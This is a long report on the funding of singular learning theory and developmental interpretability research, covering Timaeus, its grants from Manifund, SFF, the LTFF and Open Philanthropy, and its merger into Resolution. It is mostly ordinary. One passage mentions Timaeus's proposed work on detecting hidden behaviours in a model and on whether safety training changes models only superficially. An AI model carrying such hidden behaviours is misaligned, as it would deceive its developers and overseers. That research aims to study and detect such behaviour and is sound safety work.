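# Funding for singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, and the evidence that the theory predicts real training runs

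## Singular learning theory, Timaeus and the funders

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics that describes how models learn when many parameter settings give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than twenty years, with little attention from AI researchers. Since 2023 a small group of researchers, most of them at a nonprofit called Timaeus, has used it to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training, an approach they call developmental interpretability. They hope it will help make advanced AI systems safer. A few small donors paid for the first months of this work, and one of the largest philanthropic funders in AI safety now pays for most of it.

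### Training, loss and parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. To train a network, a computer gives it examples, such as stretches of text with the next word hidden, and calculates a score for how wrong its predictions are, called the loss. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new random batches of examples thousands or millions of times. The standard version of this procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). During training, researchers save copies of all the parameters, called checkpoints, so they can later examine the network at different stages.

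Training lowers a network's loss on the examples it sees, but its developers want a low loss on new examples. *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning (Isola, 2024) starts from this gap. Good performance on new data is called generalisation. Why large networks generalise so well is an old puzzle, because textbook theory suggests that a model with so many parameters will simply memorise its training data.

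### Why a network is "singular"

Every possible setting of a model's parameters is like a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Ordinary statistics assumes that the lowest ground is a single point. For example, a straight line fitted to a scatter of dots has two parameters, slope and height, and changing either one gives a different line, so only one setting is best. Statisticians call such a model regular. In *31*, Filan's May 2024 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the mathematician Daniel Murfet split the assumption into two parts: different parameters always give different models, and even the smallest change to a parameter changes the predictions.

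Many standard theorems need both parts. The best known describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads weight over all settings of the parameters instead of picking one, and shifts that weight as data arrive. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. In a regular model, the posterior narrows into a bell curve around the true parameters as the amount of data grows.

Neural networks break this assumption. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network computes. The same is true for any positive factor, so a continuous range of weight settings gives the same function. The settings with the lowest loss therefore form valley floors, which a bell curve can't fit. These floors can cross or come to a point, and geometers call those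 places singularities.

Murfet conceded to Filan that if rescaling were the only redundancy, it would be a boring technicality, because it is present everywhere on the map. Other redundancies depend on what the network has learned. Jesse Hoogland, a physicist by training who later co-founded Timaeus, gives an example in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to SLT for AI safety researchers. When a weight is zero, other weights that act only through it can take any value without changing the network's output. A solution with many such free weights has fewer effective parameters than one in which every weight matters. SLT's learning coefficient measures this difference and is lower for simpler solutions. Researchers estimate a version of it around a particular trained network, called the local learning coefficient (LLC).

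Two regions of parameter space can differ in both accuracy and complexity, and a Bayesian learner trades one against the other. With little data, the posterior favours a simple, somewhat inaccurate solution, but as data accumulates it moves to the accurate, more complex one, and it can jump there quite suddenly. In SLT, that jump is a phase transition. Regular models have no such trade-off because all their parameter settings are equally complex.

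The theory describes Bayesian inference, but language models are trained with SGD, which follows a single path through parameter space, whereas a Bayesian posterior covers the whole space. Proponents of the theory have mostly been open about this gap. In his introduction, Hoogland calls the relation between SGD and Bayesian inference his "overall biggest source of doubt", and Murfet told Filan that expecting similar jumps during SGD training was a guess to check by experiment, without rigorous theoretical backing.

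### From Watanabe's book to an alignment agenda

Watanabe published the main results in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. For years, only Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators worked on the theory, largely in Japan. Murfet, then an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, picked up the book after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws convinced him that deep learning had serious scientific content. He initially thought the book's premise, that geometry could be a tool for statistics, could not possibly be true, and he put it away. He later returned to it and began supervising students on the subject. In October 2021, one of them, Liam Carroll, finished a master's thesis on phase transitions in small networks.

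Murfet began to connect SLT to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, after Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, emailed to ask what the theory could contribute to it. Murfet didn't answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet said no, because the alignment research he could follow as a mathematician seemed to him far from statistical learning. He changed his mind after reading more, and partly because he had come to expect very capable AI within his working life. He then sketched what he called the "SLT for Alignment Plan". An analogy with embryology guided the plan. If structure appears in a network in stages, as organs do in an embryo, then the stages might be the right place to study it.

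Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel meanwhile explained the theory on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first appears. Filan recalls that Hoogland told him about the "weird math theory" at a conference, that he kindly told Hoogland to follow his dreams, and that some months later everybody seemed to be talking about it. Carroll turned his thesis into a series of posts, beginning with *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He wrote that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their implications for modern deep learning, let alone for alignment, were "still speculative".

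The posts appeared in time for a two-week summit in June 2023. Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the first week would have tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute and the second would have research talks at an inn in Berkeley. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, according to the organisers' later funding proposal on Manifund.

On 12 July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues set out the agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Most interpretability research takes a finished network and tries to work out which internal parts do what. They proposed to follow the parts as they form, one phase transition at a time. A favourite example was the induction head, a component of language models that spots a repeated sequence in a text and continues it. Earlier researchers had seen induction heads emerge over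 a short period of training. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to organise the study of the whole. They also conjectured that most of what machine learning researchers loosely call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the strict sense of SLT. In the best case, developers could spot a dangerous capability as it formed and stop or redirect the training.

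The same post lists reasons the plan might fail. Transitions could be too rare to account for most of what a network learns, or too frequent to sort through. Each transition might involve nearly the whole network. The structures might also be so unrelated to one another that understanding each one would not be enough to understand the model.

The emphasis has since shifted to training data. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argued that nearly every alignment technique in use amounts to ordinary training on different data. If researchers knew how data shape the structures inside a model, they could choose data to get the structures they want.

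### Timaeus and the Melbourne group

In October 2023 three of the agenda's four authors announced Timaeus. Hoogland became executive director. Stan van Wingerden, another physicist and the former technology chief of a trading firm, took on operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Murfet stayed in Melbourne, though the announcement credited him with establishing the agenda. The early collaborators included the statistician Susan Wei, Carroll, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student, all from Murfet's circle in Melbourne. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Hoogland while he wrote his introduction to SLT, became one of Timaeus's two advisers and was among the lead donors behind its first grant.

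In Filan's *38.2* (2024), another AXRP interview, Hoogland said that Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus built tools from it and tried to scale them up to the largest models as fast as possible. Murfet later gave up tenure to become Timaeus's head of research. In June 2026 Timaeus joined with researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute to form a larger nonprofit, now called Resolution.

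### The funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of this work. It makes grants with money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the Resolution grant the organisation's biggest yet in technical AI safety.

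The other funders are much smaller. Manifund is a nonprofit website where people post funding proposals and anyone can donate to them. It also gives budgets to selected people, called regrantors, who award grants on their own judgement.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Several recommenders rate the applicants separately, and an algorithm turns their ratings into proposed grants.

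The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. A small committee picks the recipients and often funds modest projects by individuals, including Carroll's posts on SLT.

### Agent foundations

Before SLT, mathematical work on alignment was mostly agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoners and decision makers. This research is associated above all with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair, who works in the field, compares it to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability. Turing wanted to understand computation well enough that people could build better computers, but Altair doubts that experiments resolved any of the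 difficulties Turing met. Murfet defends agent foundations but describes his own mathematical work on AI safety as different from it.

### What counts as a testable prediction

The most important distinction of SLT for a funder is supposed to be that experiments can test it. Looking back on 2024, Timaeus reported a series of papers that "verify key predictions" of SLT. Hoogland's 2025 talk described the method behind them, which is to treat SGD as if it were Bayesian learning, derive predictions, and test them in networks trained in the usual way. If this works, experiments can reveal errors in the theory, and donors can tell whether the research they fund is producing knowledge.

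A prediction tests the theory only if it is made before the measurement, is specific enough to be proved wrong, and concerns a network that someone actually trained.

Timing matters because a pattern is easy to find once one knows where to look. Murfet told Filan that his group had divided the training of a small language model, with about three million parameters, into four or five stages. Knowing the stages, one could see faint traces of them in the loss curve. Without that knowledge, he said, interpreting the small bumps would have felt like reading tea leaves. The 2023 list of ways the agenda could fail does well on timing, since it appeared before most of the experiments. It is weaker on specificity, because its authors never said what share of a network's structure would have to form gradually before they would call transitions "too infrequent".

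The term "phase transition" causes similar trouble. When Timaeus launched, a commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy examples. Murfet replied that it depended on what the term meant. Loss curves that stay flat, drop and flatten again are common, and many theories can accommodate them. A jump of the Bayesian posterior was, he wrote, "not established yet" outside toy models. He added that, for large enough datasets, such a jump can cause a drop in the loss only if the LLC is higher after the drop than before it. Researchers can estimate the LLC before and after a drop, and if it fell, they would have to give up the SLT explanation of that drop.

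Requiring a trained network rules out Watanabe's theorems as evidence, because they are proved and no training run could overturn them. It also rules out the experiments in Carroll's thesis, though they come closer. Carroll's page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes how he found phase transitions in small ReLU networks by sampling from the Bayesian posterior while varying the data that the networks had to model. The results matched what the theory led him to expect, but he did not use SGD, so they do not address Hoogland's doubt.

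## The first grants from small donors, 2023 and 2024

The first donors to developmental interpretability funded a test of whether it could work. In the summer of 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden asked on Manifund for funding for six months of research. They believed that phase transitions dominate neural network training, but admitted that the details were unclear.

### A six-month test

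The team planned to finish its analysis of a toy network that has to store more features than it has neurons, and then study induction heads in the same way. Next, it would look for transitions during the training of other networks whose internal mechanisms researchers already knew, sort the weights involved in each transition, and compare the results with the mechanisms in the trained networks. The team would write up the findings as papers. It also set aside money for a confidential study of whether its methods might speed up the development of more powerful AI.

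One weakness of this test was that its goals named no result that would make the team give up. The team also wrote that it expected the six months to "confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". In February 2024 Timaeus reported that it had validated the basic premises. It had set out to find phase transitions, but by then it was writing about "developmental stages", some of them slow.

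The project page records $144,650. Timaeus reported $142,000 when it launched that October, and Manifund (2026), which dates the grant to August 2023, rounds it to $143,000. Richardson's review for Manifund, *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), counted $143,200 from four regrantors: Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. The remaining $1,450 presumably came from other users of the site.

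The regrantors made small grants, but with money that wasn't their own, so they weren't small donors in the ordinary sense. Manifund planned to give away about $2 million through regrantors in the programme's first six months, and Timaeus received roughly 7% of that amount.

Kidd gave $20,000 out of a budget of $50,000. He is co-director of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. He had read several posts and watched several talks about the agenda, but wrote that he still didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". He thought he could judge the people better than the research. Hoogland had impressed him as a MATS scholar, and Murfet at a conference in Australia. He also liked the idea of an AI safety lab in Melbourne, and he knew many physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way to enter the field.

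Kidd also had to decide quickly, because Hoogland and Murfet had told him they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. He thought larger funders were slower or more reluctant. Hoogland estimated that one paper would cost $40,000, or about a year of an assistant's time. Kidd paid for half and invited other regrantors to "fund another half-paper".

Kidd also cited Hubinger's support, including Hubinger's own grant to the project. Richardson considers a former mentor like Hubinger the ideal regrantor, because a mentor knows things about a person that a distant donor can't. That is a fair argument for the grant, but the four regrantors didn't all judge the mathematics independently, since at least one relied on another. Looking back, Richardson didn't claim he could judge the agenda either, and gave some weight to endorsements from two other alignment researchers,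 Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth.

### Jaan Tallinn's money

When the team posted its proposal, it had no other funding but had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and to Lightspeed Grants, a separate round that ran at the same time. Both awarded it grants. For the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus through its own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed. The total is about $455,000, the figure Manifund now cites. Richardson's figure of $500,000 seems to be rounded up.

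Tallinn gave all of the $455,400, which was about three quarters of the money Timaeus is known to have raised in 2023.

It is hard to say how much the Manifund grant helped to bring in this larger one. Manifund (2025) wrote that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd "likely helped Timaeus raise more from SFF". Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that the early support had played a significant role, but Richardson thought that SFF would probably have funded Timaeus anyway. Manifund was making a case for its own regranting programme, so its view deserves somewhat less weight. Its claim about speed is better supported, because Hoogland said that the first grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise could have. Manifund used the term "funder chicken" for the usual delay, in which each funder waits for another to go first.

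The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grants are weaker evidence of broad approval than their size suggests, because a few enthusiastic recommenders can be enough for a large grant. In the notes to its 2023 list, SFF explained that its process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. In the next round, Timaeus received another $343,000, including a $40,000 advance, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Twelve recommenders took part, six in a main track and three in each of two specialised tracks, and all of the money for Timaeus came from the main track. SFF also simulated a recommender with the average preferences of all twelve, which allocated Timaeus nothing. This doesn't necessarily mean that the average recommender disliked the work, because recommenders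 rate how much good each further dollar would do, and a project that others are already funding can drop down the list.

### The rest of the first $800,000

In mid-2024, Timaeus reported in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* that it had secured $800,000 since October 2023. It named Manifund, SFF, the LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) as sources. AISTOF pools money from several donors and aims to make grants quickly.

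Timaeus didn't say how much each funder gave. If the total includes the first Manifund grant and the $455,400 from Tallinn, the LTFF and AISTOF together gave about $200,000. If it also includes SFF's $40,000 advance from the 2024 round, they gave closer to $160,000. Most of their money probably arrived in 2024, because the Manifund and Tallinn grants already account for the $599,700 that Manifund says Timaeus raised in 2023.

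No public record seems to separate the two amounts. AISTOF's Manifund page lists 46 projects and $4.6 million in grants, but the fund has committed more than 150 grants and raised more than $30 million, so most of its giving doesn't appear there.

### Researchers outside Timaeus

A few grants went to other people working on SLT. In mid-2023 Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI and was a Manifund regrantor, gave Matthew Farrugia-Roberts $10,530 for six weeks' work on a review of the SLT literature. Manifund featured the grant as its grant of the week when its regrantors had committed only about $70,000 in total.

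Gleave expressed doubts about the theory in his comments on the page for Farrugia-Roberts's project, *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*. He agreed that deep learning needed a new theory, because traditional statistical learning theory makes predictions that contradict what researchers see in large networks. But "grandiose theories pop up now and again", he wrote, and they rarely work out. His example was the neural tangent kernel, a theory that makes very wide networks tractable by assuming that training barely changes their parameters. He also found it a little suspicious that SLT had existed for decades before machine learning researchers took an interest. Even if SLT did explain neural networks, he added, it might help people build more powerful systems as well as safer ones. He decided the idea was worth a small grant but said he was not endorsing it.

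The literature review never appeared. Farrugia-Roberts recruited some co-authors and produced a sketch, but he called the project a failure in his progress report. In the same six weeks, he also replicated an earlier experiment on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. That replication became the basis of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, one of the main papers to come out of the agenda. Although the grant failed at its stated purpose, the work it funded was probably good value for the money.

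The Survival and Flourishing Fund also listed $20,000 for the organisers of the 2023 SLT summit, and $50,900 through Lightspeed for an entry called "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". The second grant presumably went to Liam Carroll, but the fund had not yet listed its purpose, pending Lightspeed's announcement.

There seems to be no public record of a separate grant to Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne in these two years. The university appears on neither SFF list. Some of the first Manifund grant may have reached the group indirectly, since Kidd expected much of the research to happen there. In 2024 the Gradient Institute, a Sydney nonprofit that advises Australian companies and government on AI policy, agreed to share the cost of some projects with Timaeus. Timaeus did not disclose the amount.

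| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000 | Organisers of the SLT summit |
| Mid-2023 | Gleave, through Manifund | $10,530 | Literature review by Farrugia-Roberts |
| August 2023 | Four regrantors and others, through Manifund | $144,650 | Six-month test of developmental interpretability |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing Fund | $426,000 | General support of Timaeus |
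| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $29,400 | General support of Timaeus |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $50,900 | "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" |
| By mid-2024 | LTFF and AISTOF | Roughly $160,000 to $200,000 together, by subtraction | Timaeus; no details |
| From mid-2024 | Donors on Manifund | $80,680 | Second appeal by Timaeus |
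| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 | General support of Timaeus |
| 2024 | Gradient Institute | Unknown | Joint projects with Timaeus |

On these figures, Timaeus raised about $1.2 million over the two years, roughly two thirds of it from Tallinn. SFF's lists also include grants from him to two of the other funders, the LTFF in 2023 and Manifund in 2024. The field therefore had fewer independent sources of money than the number of funders in the table suggests.

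### Working on a short runway

With only a few hundred thousand dollars, Timaeus couldn't plan very far ahead. In February 2024 it had six people (three core members, two research assistants and a research lead) and enough money to last until October. It needed senior researchers most of all, but it was paying "well below standard rates within AI safety research" and expected to lose excellent candidates if that continued.

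The pay may have been low, judging by figures on the grant pages. Hoogland's price for a paper implied paying a research assistant about $40,000 a year. Farrugia-Roberts had asked for a salary of $91,260 a year. To check whether that was reasonable, Gleave compared it with American doctoral stipends of about $50,000, salaries of $80,000 to $175,000 for research engineers at FAR.AI, and at least $140,000 for a machine learning researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The comparison with Timaeus' assistants is rough because they worked remotely and some lived in cheaper places than the San Francisco Bay Area.

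By mid-2024 the Timaeus team had grown to the equivalent of 6.5 full-time people, and new grants had extended its funding to 1 January 2025. Timaeus returned to Manifund and asked for $670,000 to spend over eight months. This time it proposed work on practical safety problems, such as detecting hidden behaviours in a model and measuring whether safety training changes a model deeply or only superficially.

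The largest item in the budget was $355,000 for researchers and research assistants, the equivalent of 3.4 full-time people. Another $145,000 would pay for the equivalent of 1.8 people in the core team and support staff. Computing would cost $55,000, and travel and retreats $30,000. The remaining $85,000 was for a buffer and the fees of Ashgro, the charity that receives and administers grants for Timaeus as its fiscal sponsor. Timaeus also divided the total by priority: $100,000 to complete projects that already had some funding, $410,000 for projects that had none, and $160,000 to work faster with two more assistants and more computing.

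The research budget line comes to about $157,000 per person per year. That may include taxes and other employment costs, but it is far more than the previous year's $40,000. The fundraising appeal was probably partly an attempt to pay people normal salaries.

### Gleave's second comment

Gleave, who had been sceptical of SLT a year earlier, also commented on the new appeal. He was impressed by how well Timaeus had carried out its plans, writing that it had quickly assembled a strong team that worked well together and had produced a substantial amount of research and outreach. He found its research vision distinctive. He gave Timaeus some credit for popularising the study of how networks change throughout training, and noted that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group, had begun similar work.

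But he said he hadn't had time to evaluate the research in depth and didn't want other people to defer to him on it. He didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. He remained sceptical of this kind of theory because he had seen several elegant approximations, including the neural tangent kernel, turn out not to explain very much, so he would want more evidence than usual before he believed in this one. If it proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognise that eventually and move to something else valuable.

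Gleave declared two conflicts of interest, both of which he considered small. He met with Timaeus about once a month as an informal adviser and was listed on its website, but he had no board seat and managed no one there. Hoogland also worked from FAR.Labs, a shared office owned by Gleave's organisation, which might earn some rent if Timaeus hired more people nearby. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and said that such conflicts were acceptable as long as donors disclosed them. He added that Manifund would very likely support even a grant from Gleave to his own organisation if Gleave thought the project important.

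Gleave supported the team because it was productive and likely to change course if it was wrong. That is a sensible reason to fund people, but it could hold even if SLT were false as an account of neural networks. Kidd had reasoned similarly. Neither offered a technical argument that the theory's predictions would hold, and both said they didn't fully understand it. Their grants therefore aren't evidence for the theory, and neither are later grants from funders who took these early ones as a recommendation.

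### What the shortfall changed

The second appeal raised $80,680, or 12% of its target. This was less than Timaeus had asked for just to finish its partly funded projects, and would have covered slightly under one month of the proposed budget. SFF's $343,000 from later in 2024 would have covered about four more months.

In early 2025, Hoogland wrote that the team had gone straight to the last project on its list, an evaluation meant to distinguish a model that has memorised a benchmark from one that generalises, because of the missing money and new possibilities in other research. When he closed the project in August 2026, he again cited the shortfall and changed priorities to explain why the team hadn't tried to complete all four proposed projects, one of which it never did. His explanations don't show how much would have been different with full funding.

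Matching the early grants to particular results is just as hard. Timaeus noted in its first progress report that two of the papers it listed had been mostly or entirely finished before it launched in October 2023. Murfet and several of his co-authors had university posts or other support, and general grants like SFF's paid for whatever the team was doing at the time.

Other funders kept Timaeus going. Hoogland named the UK AI Security Institute, SFF and Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, dates Open Philanthropy's award to January 2025 in *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Timaeus had expected to run out of money that month.

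## Open Philanthropy's grants and the merger into Resolution

In January 2025, Timaeus received an award worth more than everything it had raised in the previous two years. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list it as two grants for operating expenses, totalling $1,557,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended. The entry gives a one-sentence reason: Timaeus wants to use SLT to understand how training data and a model's architecture determine how the model generalises, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment".

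That sentence describes an aim. Open Philanthropy cited no experiment and didn't say whether the theory's predictions had held up. Its staff may have studied the research closely before recommending the grants, but they don't seem to have published an assessment.

### How much Timaeus received in 2025

Early that year, Timaeus (2025) reported having about $2.5 million for 2025, with a staff of eight that it expected to grow to as many as twelve. The two new grants and the $343,000 from SFF's late 2024 round add up to exactly $1.9 million, so about $600,000 of the year's funding must have come from elsewhere. The round total may be a coincidence, or Open Philanthropy may have taken SFF's money into account when deciding how much to give.

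Manifund later reported that Timaeus got two grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million, which together are more than twice the January total. Most likely, the $1.5 million is the January total rounded down, and the $2 million came later in the year, after Timaeus had published its own figure. But there seems to be no public record of a later grant, so Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 is at least $1.56 million and perhaps about $3.6 million.

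### The UK AI Security Institute

Some of the missing $600,000 may have come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research. Hoogland named it as a funder, but neither organisation seems to have disclosed an amount.

Timaeus was working with the institute on two projects in early 2025. One was the evaluation meant to distinguish memorising from generalising. The other was a study of how far a model can be compressed, which matters for security because a smaller file is easier to steal from a data centre.

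The institute also contributed researchers' time. Edmund Lau, who had led the development of the standard method for estimating the LLC, worked there when he co-wrote *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which links the LLC to how far a network can be compressed.

The institute's public grant programmes give a rough idea of the sums it pays. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project, a larger fund that the institute set up that July with governments, companies and charities, made grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The partnership with Timaeus seems to be older than either fund, so any money for it probably did not come from them.

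The Alignment Project did support research close to SLT. UK AISI asked applicants for work on training dynamics and on the inductive bias of SGD, meaning which solutions SGD tends to find when several would fit the data. More than 800 people or groups applied, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners. In one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, it could narrow the gap between theory and practice that worries Hoogland by changing the training method to suit the mathematics.

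### Open Philanthropy's call for research

Open Philanthropy explained its interest in this kind of theory more fully in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). The call, which closed in April 2025, offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. One area, the "theoretical study of inductive biases", included research on how a model's internal structure develops during training, which is close to a definition of developmental interpretability.

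A longer guide for applicants, now on Coefficient Giving's website, suggests investigating how deep learning differs from the idealised limits studied in SLT and in the neural tangent kernel, the theory that had made Gleave wary. The same part of the guide cites work by Hoogland and colleagues as an example of tracking new structure during training. So Open Philanthropy considered SLT worth funding, but also invited research into where the theory fails.

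Open Philanthropy also required applicants in this area to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. It preferred theorists who would test their ideas regularly, first in toy models and then in real language models as early as possible. It thought experiments were more sensible than mathematics for any question about current models that an experiment could answer. It wanted theory mainly for questions that experiments can't settle, such as how a model would behave across every possible input.

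These conditions are similar to the case that Timaeus makes for its own work. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas in the call, but inductive biases was not one of them. The starred topic for theorists was estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings. Open Philanthropy set a "high bar" for foundational research on agency, the topic in the call closest to agent foundations, partly because it thought the topic had attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability justified. It did not set that bar for inductive biases.

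The January grants were probably unrelated to this call. The $2 million grant that Manifund mentions could have come through the call, but there seems to be no public record of that.

### From Sequent to Resolution

On 10 June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and colleagues announced a new nonprofit called Sequent. Irving was chief scientist at UK AISI and had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish the now standard practice of training language models on human feedback. Of the seven founders named in the announcement, Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from UK AISI, and Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. More researchers from both organisations joined them. The Gradient Institute, which had worked with Timaeus, described this as a merger.

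The founders changed the name to Resolution after two weeks because they discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a software verification company called Sequent about a month earlier. Resolution gave two technical meanings for the new name, a method of generating proofs in logic and the resolution of singularities. The second is a way of rewriting a singular shape so that it becomes smooth, and Watanabe's main proofs depend on it.

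Resolution's founders argued in their launch announcement that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how companies train their largest models. They thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years and doubted that small groups could do so in time. They argued that a large organisation could put theorists from different fields in the same building and afford the security that AI companies might demand before sharing their strongest models.

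The founders said they also merged because they thought one large organisation would find it easier to raise funds than several small ones. They wanted $100 million to $150 million to begin with. If the first research went well, they would prepare to raise at least ten times as much. They planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley and others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

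Most of the growth the founders hoped for would come from automation. AI systems had become much better at running experiments and proving theorems since late 2025, and the founders wanted them to do a large share of the research. In his newsletter *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summed up the plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. The founders acknowledged that any of the bets could fail, and they weren't confident that automated research would work in time.

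The merger may make the field harder to enter for newcomers like the physicists and mathematicians Kidd had in mind in 2023. Resolution does not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledged that they would compete with other new organisations for the few experienced people available. They hoped partner organisations would train more researchers.

### What the $160 million pays for

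Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant was slightly larger than the founders' initial target and about 100 times the size of the January 2025 award. Resolution reported that $108 million is a base amount, which includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The team began with money from regrantors. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to find others once it has results.

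Only part of this money will go to SLT, and Resolution hasn't published a breakdown. At launch, it listed five areas of research that it was excited about:

- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, for example by having two of them debate;
- learning theory;
- heuristic arguments, which estimate what a model will do from its internal mechanisms when a full proof is out of reach;
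- game theory;
- personas, the study of simple patterns underlying a model's behaviour.

SLT is one of three topics under learning theory, alongside computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning. Resolution said the list could change and it would start with only some of the areas. It has since added an agent foundations team, according to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, and its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* advertises jobs for philosophers. Each area is supposed to have a director who reports to Irving and has wide freedom over research and hiring. The founders didn't think SLT could solve alignment alone, and wanted scalable oversight to supply what it lacks.

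As a rough estimate, learning theory would get about $22 million if the five original areas shared the base amount equally. The share could be much larger, because more than half of the named founders came from Timaeus, or smaller, because a lot of the money will pay for computing and new teams. Even $10 million would be several times the most Timaeus has reported having for a single year. SLT researchers are therefore probably much better funded than before, though not nearly as well as the headline figure suggests.

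Coefficient Giving's public explanation of the grant, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), doesn't mention SLT or Timaeus. The post, written by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work, describes Resolution in part of one sentence, as a new organisation led by Irving that is "scaling rigorous alignment research". It gives the grant as an example of Coefficient Giving's willingness to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction.

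Its general reasons for spending more would apply to almost any strong AI safety team. It thinks AI could transform society within a few years. It also expects that other donors may soon bring large amounts of new money, and it wants organisations to be ready to use that money. New groups need time to hire and plan, so it considers a dollar now more useful to them than a dollar in two years.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The Resolution grant is nearly as large as the 2024 total, but would be at most 16% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving also granted Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only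 one person besides the main investigator. It didn't say whether it followed that procedure for Resolution.

The small 2025 grant is probably better evidence about SLT than the large 2026 one, because Open Philanthropy named the theory as its reason for the first. A funder who thought SLT unlikely to work could still have made the second out of confidence in Irving and in automated research.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

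Manifund used the Resolution grant to assess how well its regrantors had done, by asking what the money they gave Timaeus would be worth if it had been an investment in a startup.

When investors buy a share of a startup, the price they pay implies a value for the whole company. If a company sells the same fraction of itself each time it raises money, its value rises in proportion to the amount raised. A company that sells 20% for $1 million is worth $5 million, and one that sells 20% for $10 million is worth $50 million. Manifund treated each year's donations to Timaeus as a single round and assumed that Timaeus had sold the same fraction every year, so it could compare the amounts directly.

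Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. For 2026, Manifund credited it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is about 53 times that amount. Manifund estimated that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but thought that Irving might deserve much of the credit. At that multiple, the $143,000 from Manifund in 2023 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that its regrantors had given to all projects combined.

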